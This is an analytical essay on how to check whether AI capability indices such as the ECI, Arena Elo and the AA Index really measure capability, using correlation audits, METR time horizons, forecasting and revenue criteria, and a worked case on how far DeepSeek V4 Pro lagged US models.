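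Research findings also tend to hold when a different index is used. Wang and colleagues studied which tasks AI models choose and whether those choices change with capability. More capable models were less likely to contradict themselves by, for example, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The correlation between capability and the frequency of such contradictions was −0.70 with Arena Elo, −0.79 with the ECI and −0.82 with GPQA Diamond. Of the 15 correlations Wang and colleagues checked, 14 kept the same sign under all six alternative measures, and the exception was close to zero to begin with.

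This is good evidence that the indices share something, and that a researcher who needs only a rough ordering of models can use any of them. But they might share something other than capability. Release date, one of the six alternative measures, contains no test results, yet it produced almost the same figure as Arena Elo for contradictory choices (−0.69).

### Campbell and Fiske's requirement

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to collect convergent and discriminant evidence together. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations in one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Agreement between two measures of the same trait is stronger evidence when their methods differ more, and it shows little beyond reliability if the methods are nearly identical. Measures of the same trait should also agree more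 than measures of different traits do, even when the measures of different traits share a method.

Suppose researchers measure coding and writing ability, each with benchmarks and with human votes. The table gives two possible sets of results.

| Pair of measures | Shared feature | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmarks and coding votes | Trait | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Writing benchmarks and writing votes | Trait | 0.80 | 0.80 |
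| Coding benchmarks and writing benchmarks | Method | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Coding votes and writing votes | Method | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Coding benchmarks and writing votes | Neither | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The two coding measures correlate at 0.80 in both cases. This supports the claim that they measure coding in case 1 but not in case 2, where the coding benchmarks agree even better with writing benchmarks, and almost as well with votes about writing. Publishing only the first row would hide this difference.

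Most reports of agreement between capability indices consist of that first row. The data from Wang and colleagues also allow a comparison with release date. The AA Index had a rank correlation of at least 0.75 with all six measures, including release date, and it correlated with release date at least as strongly as with Arena Elo. Newer models are generally better, so release date is related to capability. Still, an index that tracks release date as closely as it tracks a rival measure of capability has not met Campbell and Fiske's second requirement.

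### What the indices have in common

Indices can share benchmarks. The IRT scale in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* is the clearest case, because all its data come from the firm whose index it matches. The match shows that hand-set and fitted weights give similar rankings, but it can't show that the benchmarks measure capability.

Two indices that share benchmarks can agree even if those benchmarks measure no common ability. If each index averages ten uncorrelated benchmarks and five are shared, the indices will correlate at 0.5. Overlap adds much less when the benchmarks are already highly correlated. At the average correlation of 0.79 that Zhu found on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, two such indices would correlate at 0.987 with the overlap and 0.974 without it. Removing shared benchmarks is therefore necessary, but it may barely change the correlation,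 because very different benchmarks can agree for other reasons.

The indices also rate many of the same models, and models in the same family have similar strengths. The interval for the ECI and Arena Elo treats the 53 models as independent. If they carried only as much information as 20 independent models, the interval would run from about 0.84 to 0.97.

Developers' goals and budgets can also make indices agree. A well-funded company can raise both its models' benchmark scores and the votes they receive, so two indices could agree about which company's models are best even if they measured separate abilities.

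The most important thing they share may be time. Let X and Y be two indices, with

X = T + A and Y = T + B,

where T is the trend by release date, and A and B are everything else that affects each score. Suppose A and B are unrelated to each other and to T. The correlation between the indices is then

r = var(T) / √[(var(T) + var(A)) × (var(T) + var(B))].

If T has a standard deviation of 15 points, and A and B have standard deviations of 5, then r = 225 / 250 = 0.9. Among models released on the same day, T is constant and r is zero. If scores follow a bell curve, the two indices would order 86% of all pairs of models the same way, but only half of the pairs released together. They would be useless for choosing between this month's models, despite their overall correlation of 0.9. They would also pass the check in *Frontier Lag*, which set 0.80 in advance as the correlation below which it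 would discuss disagreement between the ECI and Arena Elo.

To estimate how much of an observed correlation comes from time, an auditor can calculate a partial correlation, which removes the straight-line effect of release date from both indices. If the indices correlate with each other at *r* and each correlates with release date at *d*, the partial correlation is (*r* − *d*²) / (1 − *d*²). The table applies this formula to the observed correlation of 0.934.

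| Each index's correlation with date | Correlation left after removing date |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 |

Zhu found that release date predicts about half of the variation in the general factor, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.71. Accounting for a link that strong would leave most of the agreement between the indices intact. The link could be stronger among the 53 models, depending on how many years they cover. Date alone is unlikely to explain the agreement, because each index would have to correlate with date at nearly 0.97. But even with a correlation of 0.934 across several years of releases, the indices could easily agree much less on models of the same age.

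### A test on 56 benchmarks

In September 2026 Desai and colleagues applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to individual benchmarks. They labeled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured. Seventeen benchmarks covered four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization), and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. They gave each of 53 models from 31 families up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark. The open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters.

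A full multitrait-multimethod matrix needs every concept measured by every method, which existing benchmarks don't provide. Desai and colleagues instead compared the average correlation between model rankings on benchmarks with the same label with the average for benchmarks with different labels. To calculate confidence intervals, they resampled whole families of models, since models in a family tend to have similar scores. They also repeated the analysis separately for older and newer models.

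| Result | All 53 models | 27 released before October 2024 | 26 released since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within capability concepts minus agreement within safety concepts | +0.29 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| Agreement within capability concepts minus agreement between them (without summarization) | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Correlation of refusal with over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |

The second row matters most for indices because it shows that capability benchmarks agree just as well when their makers say they measure different things, so they meet Campbell and Fiske's first requirement but not the second. A high correlation between a capability index and a new "reasoning" benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning, since a knowledge benchmark would probably correlate with the index as highly. One general ability could explain the result, but so could a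 shared cause such as time or money. Splitting the models at October 2024 doesn't settle which, because each half still covers well over a year of releases. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of a dominant general factor.

They also looked at answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one IRT model with a single ability and another with a separate ability for each benchmark, then compared how well the two predicted held-out answers. They measured this with AUC, the chance that the predictions rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. The gain for refusal and over-refusal was 0.062, so the method can detect a large difference.

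The evidence that methods drive agreement varies in strength, and the clearest comes from bias benchmarks. If these benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, two gender benchmarks should agree more than the gender and race parts of a single benchmark. Instead, the correlation was 0.72 higher on average between parts of the same benchmark.

The comparison of scoring formats is harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared format and a shared concept each added to the correlation between pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. A shared format, meaning that both benchmarks used an AI judge or neither did, added 0.53, while a shared concept added nothing. But every AI-judged benchmark in that group measured refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks used an AI judge, so format and concept almost coincide. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks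 count as sharing a format because neither uses an AI judge, but their high correlation could come from general ability instead. The estimate didn't change when another AI model replaced the default judge, which rules out a quirk of one judge but doesn't separate the effect of format from that of concept.

### When a change of index changes the result

*Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026, is a useful test of how much the choice of index matters, because it repeated its main analyses on three scales. For each academic paper, it measured how far the strongest model tested was behind the best one available at the time of testing. When a paper gave no testing date, *Frontier Lag* assumed testing took place 180 days before publication.

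| | ECI | Arena Elo | AA Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap to the best model | 10.45 | 94.43 | 5.0 |
| Growth in the gap per year | 4.07 | 28.84 | 6.92 |
| Yearly growth as a share of the median gap | 39% | 31% | 138% |
| Median gap to a stronger model in the same family | 12.63 | 111.89 | 0 |

The first row is positive on every scale, which was almost guaranteed because a model can't be far ahead of the best one available. The second row, which shows growth in the gap, is more informative because the gap could have shrunk. It grew on all three scales and under all six of the audit's assumptions about testing dates, so the claim that researchers are falling further behind doesn't depend on the index.

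How fast the gap grows depends on the index. Each year, it grows by more than its median size on the AA Index, but by only about a third of its median size on Arena Elo and the ECI. The assumed testing date also matters more on the AA Index. If we assume that researchers tested models on the day of publication instead of a year earlier, the median gap becomes about twice as large on Arena Elo, four times as large on the ECI and more than seven times as large on the AA Index. Some of these differences may arise because the indices cover different papers. Arena Elo covers 64% of the papers, and the AA Index covers fewer.

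The result changes in the last row, which covers papers that tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was available and the two had been released within 90 days of each other. The ECI gap had to be positive because the audit used ECI to decide which model was stronger. The Arena Elo gap did not have to be positive, but it was also large. The median gap on the AA Index was zero, and the audit does not establish why.

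Of the 4,014 papers in the ECI analysis, 2,588 involved the same two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The AA Index analysis covered at least 3,276 papers, and at most 1,426 of them could involve other pairs. Most must therefore involve GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the median is the gap between those two models. A median of zero implies that the AA data gave both the same score. GPT-4 was clearly the stronger model, so the cause is more likely to be coarse scores for old models, or a matching rule that sent both names to one entry, than a real disagreement about capability.

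By the same reasoning, the positive result on Arena Elo is mostly a second assessment of one pair of models, although it comes from thousands of papers. The ECI figure is also sensitive to a one-day change in a release date. The audit's data put the pair's releases exactly 90 days apart, but OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which would exclude the pair and reduce the median gap from 12.63 to 8.54.

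Claims about the size of a particular gap depend most on which index is used. For example, indices that agree well overall have produced conflicting estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind the American frontier.

### How to audit agreement

An auditor who wants to know what a high correlation is worth can work through five checks.

1. Count the shared inputs. List the benchmarks, data sources and AI judges behind each index, remove whatever appears in both, and recalculate the scores. Use a single version of each index. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* detected five changes of scale in the AA Index between September 2025 and October 2026, and a correlation that mixes versions would partly reflect those changes.

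2. Correlate the indices within release windows, such as three or six months, and average the results. Some drop is normal even if both indices are valid. Suppose capability has a standard deviation of 15 points across all models and 5 points within a quarter, and each index has an independent error of 4 points. The correlation would be 0.93 overall and 0.61 within a quarter. A result near 0.6 would then be reassuring, while one near zero would mean that the indices agree only about the passage of time.

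3. Remove the effect of date statistically. Windows may contain too few models for a reliable estimate, whereas a partial correlation uses all of them. It assumes a straight-line trend, so the auditor should check that a curved trend gives a similar answer. Neither method can separate real progress from other things that change over time.

4. Compare each index with something it shouldn't measure, such as the length of a model's answers. Suppose two indices correlate at 0.60 within release windows, and each correlates with answer length at 0.55. Removing length would reduce their agreement to about 0.43. If an index agrees with answer length as well as it agrees with the other index, the agreement is poor evidence that either one measures capability.

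5. Examine the models on which the indices disagree. At a correlation of 0.934, predicting one index from the other leaves a typical error of 36% of a standard deviation, and the largest errors deserve individual attention. *Frontier Lag* identifies three kinds of model that the ECI may misplace: coding specialists, models tuned for fields such as medicine or law, and older models that nobody retested when Epoch AI added reasoning settings. The auditor should also sort the disagreements by developer. If one company's models do better in votes than on benchmarks, the company may have tuned them to please voters, or the benchmark harness may handle them badly. Rerunning a few benchmarks with the developer's recommended settings would help to tell these apart.

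## Checking an index against outcomes outside it

Two indices can agree because they share benchmarks, because the same well-funded companies do well on both, or because both rise over the same years. If both measure the same distorted signal, Caban argues, their agreement only reflects the distortion. A stronger check is whether an index predicts a criterion (an outcome outside the index), such as the length of programming jobs a model can finish or how much customers will pay to use it.

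This check is only as good as the outcome chosen for it. If the outcome is one of the index's inputs, the index is partly predicting itself. If a company measures the outcome for its own model, the result may be inflated for the same reasons as the model's benchmark scores. If the models span many years, anything that rises over time will look like a good predictor. The hardest test is to predict outcomes for models released within a few months of each other and record the predictions before anyone knows the results. Zhu's prediction of hidden benchmark scores was a weaker test, because all the scores came from one leaderboard.

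### Predicting time horizons

The best-studied criterion is METR's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced to give benchmark results a real-world meaning. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

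*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether its capability scale, the basis of the ECI, predicts these horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on a random 60% of the models, and checked it on the other 40%. The R² was 0.85, and the fitted relationship was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

where *C* is capability on the paper's original scale. GPT-4, at 1.60, gets a horizon of just under 4 minutes. GPT-5, at 2.65, gets about 3 hours, compared with the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured.

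Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², even though both it and most of METR's tasks test software engineering.

This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of the combined scale. Each single benchmark covers fewer models, often from a narrower range of years, and R² falls when the horizons vary less, even if the prediction errors stay the same size. For example, halving the standard deviation of the horizons would lower an R² of 0.85 to 0.40. A fairer comparison would test the scale and each benchmark on the same models and include release date as a rival predictor, since METR found that frontier horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

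The random split also makes the test easier than a forecast, because most of the held-out 40% of models were released between models used to fit the line. Even with an R² of 0.85, the typical error is 39% of the standard deviation in log horizons. If that standard deviation is 2.5 doublings, the typical error is about one doubling, or seven months of progress. The scale could then easily separate a 2023 model from a 2025 one, but not two models released in the same season.

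Time horizons were not among the 38 benchmarks in the 2025 data, so that result isn't circular, but they are now an input to the ECI. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says the figures come directly from METR. The ECI's methodology accepts only scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch would have to convert the horizons from minutes before using them. To avoid circularity, anyone repeating the test on the current index would need to refit it without METR's results.

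### Is the time horizon itself valid?

A criterion needs validating too. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain, METR's original method assumes that a model's log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

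log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t),

where *t* is the human time, α reflects the model's ability and β is how quickly success falls with length. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that all the models share, and their new estimates predicted held-out results better.

The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range that take people longer are barely harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. An index that correctly showed a small gain between two early models could seem wrong when compared with a large jump in their horizons.

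The human times are also uncertain. METR had no usable human measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Longer tasks aren't always harder for individual models. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that the model succeeded on a quarter of the 2-to-4-hour tasks but about half of the 4-to-16-hour ones.

METR acknowledges that the tasks cover little of the economy. They are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, and that on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. If an index predicts time horizons, that is therefore good evidence that it tracks skill at well-defined software work, but weaker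 evidence about anything else.

Time horizons also can't test an index's scores for the leading models of December 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The last model it lists is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026 and added to the page in May.

### Forecasts and later measurements

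Several people have used indices to forecast time horizons for particular models. The first two forecasts in the table are Epoch's, as reported by Mordi in *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon*.

| Model | Basis of the forecast | Forecast | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ECI | 2.6 hours | 4.8 hours (95% interval 1.8 to 20.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | ECI | 3.5 hours | About 6 hours |
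| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's version of the ECI | 40.3 hours | At least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Another IRT scale | 16 hours | At least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) |

The first two forecasts were too low by a little less than one doubling, about the error we would expect with an R² of 0.85. At Epoch's rough rate of 5 ECI points per doubling, each error equals about 4 points. The forecasts also ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, at 4.9 hours. But Understanding AI describes GPT-5.2 as the leader before Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon was twice as long. METR had already published a figure for Gemini 3 Pro by then, so the ECI forecasts ranked the wrong model first among models released within weeks of each other. METR's intervals are so wide that its own order could be wrong too.

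The two forecasts for Mythos Preview came from very good fits. The fit in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had an R² above 0.99 on the log scale, and the one in Donahue's (2026) *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* had an R² of 0.977 on 14 reasoning models. Yet one forecast was 2.5 times the other, and METR's interval contains both. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, so the measurement was too imprecise to show which forecast was better.

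### Forecasting in simulated worlds

Forecasting simulated events is a newer criterion that avoids some of these problems, because no developer can have trained a model on the answers. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) had 24 models forecast events in three computer simulations: a city-building game, a strategy game and an epidemic. They paused each simulation, gave the models a written report on it and asked what would happen next. Then they ran it forward from that point, typically 1,000 times with different random seeds, to find out how likely each event was.

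For most yes-or-no questions, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. A forecast of 50% for an event that happens in 30% of the runs gets a penalty of 0.04. Real-world forecasting tests can't score forecasts this precisely, because each event either happens or doesn't.

Across all nine tasks, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the ECI (95% interval 0.69 to 0.93). The correlations for individual tasks varied much more.

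| Simulation | Task | Rank correlation with the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| City | Events of middling probability | 0.80 |
| City | Rare events | 0.75 |
| City | Quantities, such as population | 0.82 |
| Strategy game | Events of middling probability | 0.18 |
| Strategy game | Rare events | 0.34 |
| Strategy game | Quantities | 0.59 |
| Strategy game | Updating on a new fact | 0.38 |
| Epidemic | Infections without a vaccine | 0.75 (0.49 to 0.88) |
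| Epidemic | Infections with a vaccine | 0.67 (0.34 to 0.85) |

The combined correlation is higher than any of the separate ones because averaging the tasks cancels out some of the noise. The separate figures are more useful for choosing a model for one kind of forecast. But with 24 models, a correlation of 0.18 has a confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so the ranking of the tasks by correlation is unreliable.

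The strategy game gave the weakest result because every model's forecasts were too low on average for events of middling probability, which hid a difference in skill. Models with a higher ECI were much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones (a rank correlation of 0.72). But none of the 24 models beat a simple forecast based on how often similar events happened in other games. An index can therefore rank models sensibly on a task they all do badly, and a buyer who looked only at the ranking would miss that.

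Models with a choice of reasoning settings also ran at the lowest one, whereas the ECI uses each model's best result across settings. This mismatch probably weakened the correlations. But Lee and colleagues chose models of widely varying capability, which tends to strengthen correlations. Forecasting from a written report is also a test taken at a computer, so the result is more like agreement with another benchmark than evidence from a workplace.

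### What customers pay for

Spending is further removed from benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* tracked weekly revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line of text. The paper measured capability on its own IRT scale, not with the AA Index.

The median frontier model lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period and kept about 4% after a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The study's explanation is that customers choose by comparing capability and price, so a model loses share when its rivals improve, even though it hasn't changed. In its demand model,

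rate at which share decays = sensitivity of demand to capability × growth in rivals' capability.

For example, if each unit of capability raises the natural logarithm of demand by 2, and rivals gain 1.6 units a year, the logarithm of a model's share falls by 3.2 a year, which leaves about 4% of the original share after one year. Without further adjustment, the formula matched the observed decay rates across twelve types of use on average, including in data the study hadn't used for fitting. The estimated sensitivity of demand to capability was also stable when the study accounted for each developer's general popularity in each quarter, and when it measured capability with different sets of benchmarks.

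This is some of the best evidence that benchmark scores track something people value, but an important weakness is that customers can read leaderboards. If a high score leads developers to try a model, the score helps cause the revenue it seems to predict. A better test would be whether customers keep using a model after trying it on their own work.

A general score also predicts demand better for some kinds of work than for others. Within programming, which makes up half of the classified traffic, a frontier model's share halves in about nine weeks. In role-play, halving takes about seven months, and in translation the share doesn't decay at all. Perhaps older models already translate well enough for most customers. Whatever the cause, translation companies have little reason to switch to a model with a higher general score. The marketplace also leaves out large companies with negotiated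 contracts and the developers' own consumer products, where people switch models less freely or have no choice.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to a job because it uses real freelance projects. A model's score is the share of projects on which people judge its work at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic published results for three recent models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

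| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | About 21% | About 21% |
| AA Index, version 5 | 65 | 58 | 57 |
| ECI | 174 | 169 (older method) | 169 |

Both indices and the freelance work put Fable 5.2 clearly ahead and the other two models close together. Percentage leads on the indices mean little, because the ECI has no true zero and the AA Index averages tests of varying difficulty. Fable 5.2's leads of 3% on the ECI and 12% to 14% on the AA Index therefore don't necessarily conflict with its succeeding about twice as often at the freelance work.

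The ECI's formula allows a better comparison. A lead of 5 ECI points would raise a score of 21% to about 43% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, but only to about 28% on one as shallow as WeirdML. The actual score of 41.3% is within that range, so a 5-point lead is compatible with twice as many successful projects. But nobody could have predicted the doubling from the ECI scores without also knowing how steep this benchmark is.

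Three models are very little evidence. Because two of them are tied, the comparison only tests which model comes first, and a worthless index would get that right a third of the time. The data could have been evidence against the indices if Fable 5.2 had come last, but they can't establish a correlation. The comparison also fails two of the conditions for a good criterion, because the Remote Labor Index is an input to the ECI (though not to the AA Index) and the developer of the leading model published the results. A useful test would need perhaps twenty models from several companies, all run by an independent group.

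The freelance results do show an absolute level of performance, which no index provides. The best of these models still falls short of a professional on more than half of the projects, and a customer couldn't learn that from a score of 174 or 65.

### Why predictions miss

Training a model on benchmark questions makes an index overpredict its performance elsewhere. If that training adds 4 points to the model's ECI without improving its ability, the time horizon forecast from the score will be about 1.7 times too long. Epoch's forecasts for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were too short, so training on benchmark questions is unlikely to explain those errors.

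The harness, or scaffold, is a more likely cause. METR tests scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, fixes failures unrelated to ability, and checks that the model had a large enough budget. Many of the ECI's scores come from outside leaderboards, whose maintainers may take less care. A model that depends heavily on a good scaffold could then do better on METR's tasks than its index score suggests. Special strengths also matter. Burnham found that Claude models are better at agentic work than their general level implies, which would fit the low forecast for Opus 4.5 but not the low forecast for GPT-5.2.

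Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. If a project has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 54% of projects, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82%. The two would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps. The tasks a model can handle are shorter when it has to succeed more often. The forecast from Anthropic's index put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 40.3 hours and its 80% horizon at 5.5 hours.

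Automatic scoring can miss problems a human reviewer would notice. METR found that agents score substantially lower when graders judge their work as a whole than when the work is scored by running tests. An index built mostly from automatically scored tasks could therefore overstate how much of a model's work is ready to use. It could also misrank models if some produce much tidier work than others.

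### What a trial with users would need

A randomized trial could measure usefulness directly, but many designs wouldn't test an index. For example, comparing people with and without an AI model shows only whether that model helps. To test an index, researchers would have to randomly assign people to several models with different scores, released at about the same time, and check whether the higher-scoring models help more.

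Such a trial would be large. Suppose the time people need for a task has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural log scale, which means that most tasks take between 60% and 165% of the typical time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model makes people 10% faster than another, the trial would need about 350 tasks per model, or more than 2,000 for six models. Having each person use several models would reduce the number, because some of the variation comes from differences between people. Experts should also grade the finished work without knowing which model helped, because time spent later fixing a model's errors offsets the time it saved.

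## A worked case: how far behind was DeepSeek V4 Pro?

In spring 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the US government disagreed about how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new open-weight model, was behind the best American models. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), put the lag at 3 to 6 months. On May 1, the US government's CAISI put it at about 8 months.

DeepSeek's estimate covers only standard reasoning benchmarks, while CAISI's covers five domains. On the reasoning benchmarks, DeepSeek found the model slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It didn't compare the model with the newer GPT-5.5. CAISI also looked at all the scores DeepSeek had published and concluded that they implied a lag of only about 2 months, which is shorter than the lag DeepSeek itself claimed.

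The ECI and the AA Index also disagree with each other. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a stronger model, Kimi K3, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) fitted trend lines to each country's best models on both indices. The trend lines describe Chinese models in general, three months later, so they are only a rough guide to DeepSeek V4 Pro's position in April.

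| Estimate | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Five domains, some tests private |
| DeepSeek on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 to 6 months | Reasoning benchmarks |
| CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores | About 2 months | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report |
| Chinese frontier in July, ECI | 6.1 months | Trend lines |
| Chinese frontier in July, AA Index | 2.9 months | Trend lines |

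### How CAISI got its scores

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. The trend chart adds seven others, so it covers 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI fitted a one-parameter IRT model, in which every task has the same slope, to results on individual tasks. It weighted domains equally, and benchmarks equally within each domain, which keeps the longest benchmarks from dominating.

Two of the nine benchmarks are held out. One is PortBench, which CAISI built and in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI used IRT to estimate DeepSeek's score on the cybersecurity benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, from a subset of the tasks.

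The resulting scores were 1260 for GPT-5.5, 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On this scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by 10:

odds ratio = 10^(gap / 400).

GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 14. Using CAISI's rounded figure, a tripling of the odds for every 200 points, gives about 12. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

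Benchmark averages differ by less than this 14-fold gap in odds, because tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose DeepSeek has a 90% chance on one task and a 10% chance on another, for an average of 50%. Multiplying the odds on each task by 14 raises those chances to 99% and 61%, for an average of 80%. Going from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by only four. Real results look similar. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%, an odds ratio of about 4.5.

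### Recomputing the gap

The next table averages CAISI's published percentages within each domain and then across domains. This illustration doesn't reproduce CAISI's fit, which uses results from individual tasks and includes more benchmarks.

| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | 79.5 | 69.5 | 59 | 57 |
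| Natural sciences | 87.5 | 81.5 | 82 | 80.5 |
| Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 | No result |
| Mathematics | 98.3 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 91.7 |
| **Average of all domains** | 83 | 71 | 63 | |
| **Average without cybersecurity, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2** | 89 | 85 | 84 | 82 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by about 8 points on the full set of benchmarks, but by less than 1 point without the cybersecurity benchmark, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 about two months before CAISI's evaluation, so someone who used only the other six benchmarks could reasonably have reported a lag of about two months instead of eight.

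But the near-tie on those six benchmarks is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, is only 3 points behind Opus 4.6 on them, but 250 Elo points behind in CAISI's full analysis. Three of the six are mathematics tests on which every model in the table scored at least 90%, so they can't separate these models well.

The three benchmarks that produce the gap probably have even more influence in CAISI's fit than in a plain average, because tasks that a model nearly always solves add little information to an IRT estimate of its ability. At DeepSeek's average scores, the three benchmarks supply about two thirds of the information about its ability but have only half of the nominal weight. Mathematics has 20% of the weight and supplies about 4% of the information.

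### Training on public tests, or a home advantage?

The evidence is mixed on whether the conflict arose because DeepSeek tuned its model to popular public tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 16 points behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench and 17 behind on ARC-AGI-2, and large gaps on held-out tests like these are consistent with tuning. But it was also 14 points behind on the cybersecurity benchmark, which is public. Selective reporting doesn't seem to explain the conflict either. CAISI used four public benchmarks, one in science and three in mathematics, that don't appear in DeepSeek's comparison table. If DeepSeek had reported only its best results, the model should have done worse on these, but it averaged 91% to Opus 4.6's 88%.

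The tests' subjects could explain the pattern at least as well as their secrecy. DeepSeek V4 Pro was strong in science and mathematics and weaker in cybersecurity, rewriting software and abstract puzzles. DeepSeek's table includes no cybersecurity tests and no puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2. If the model has this uneven profile, both estimates of its lag could be accurate for the abilities tested.

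The harness probably matters as well. On SWE-bench Verified, *DeepSeek-V4* reports 80.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. CAISI measured 74% and 79%, so a near tie became a 5-point gap. DeepSeek ran its model with its own agent software and allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI used a standard agent with a fixed token budget, and says that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of such differences. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported result on GPQA Diamond to rule out configuration errors. But GPQA Diamond consists only of questions, so this check can't show whether the agent software suited the model. PortBench and the cybersecurity benchmark both depend on that software.

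A more suspicious reading is that CAISI's test suite, which is partly unpublished, favors American models. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. In 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", as quoted by NIST. Because he wants a particular answer, CAISI needs stronger evidence to be believed.

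In response to the worry about selection, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance. That rules out picking tests after seeing DeepSeek fail them, but CAISI could still have chosen domains that suited American developers from the start. scaling01 criticizes the AA Index for its hand-picked benchmarks and weights, and the same objection applies to CAISI's five equally weighted domains.

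Some evidence counts against deliberate bias. A private foundation, not the government, made ARC-AGI-2. When CAISI later tested another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, it used a mathematics prompt from the model's developer, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, while CAISI's comparison implies about 4 months, so CAISI was no harsher than UK AISI. This evidence doesn't test PortBench itself, but an independent evaluator could do so by reading the tasks and running each model with its developer's preferred agent software.

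### Turning points into months

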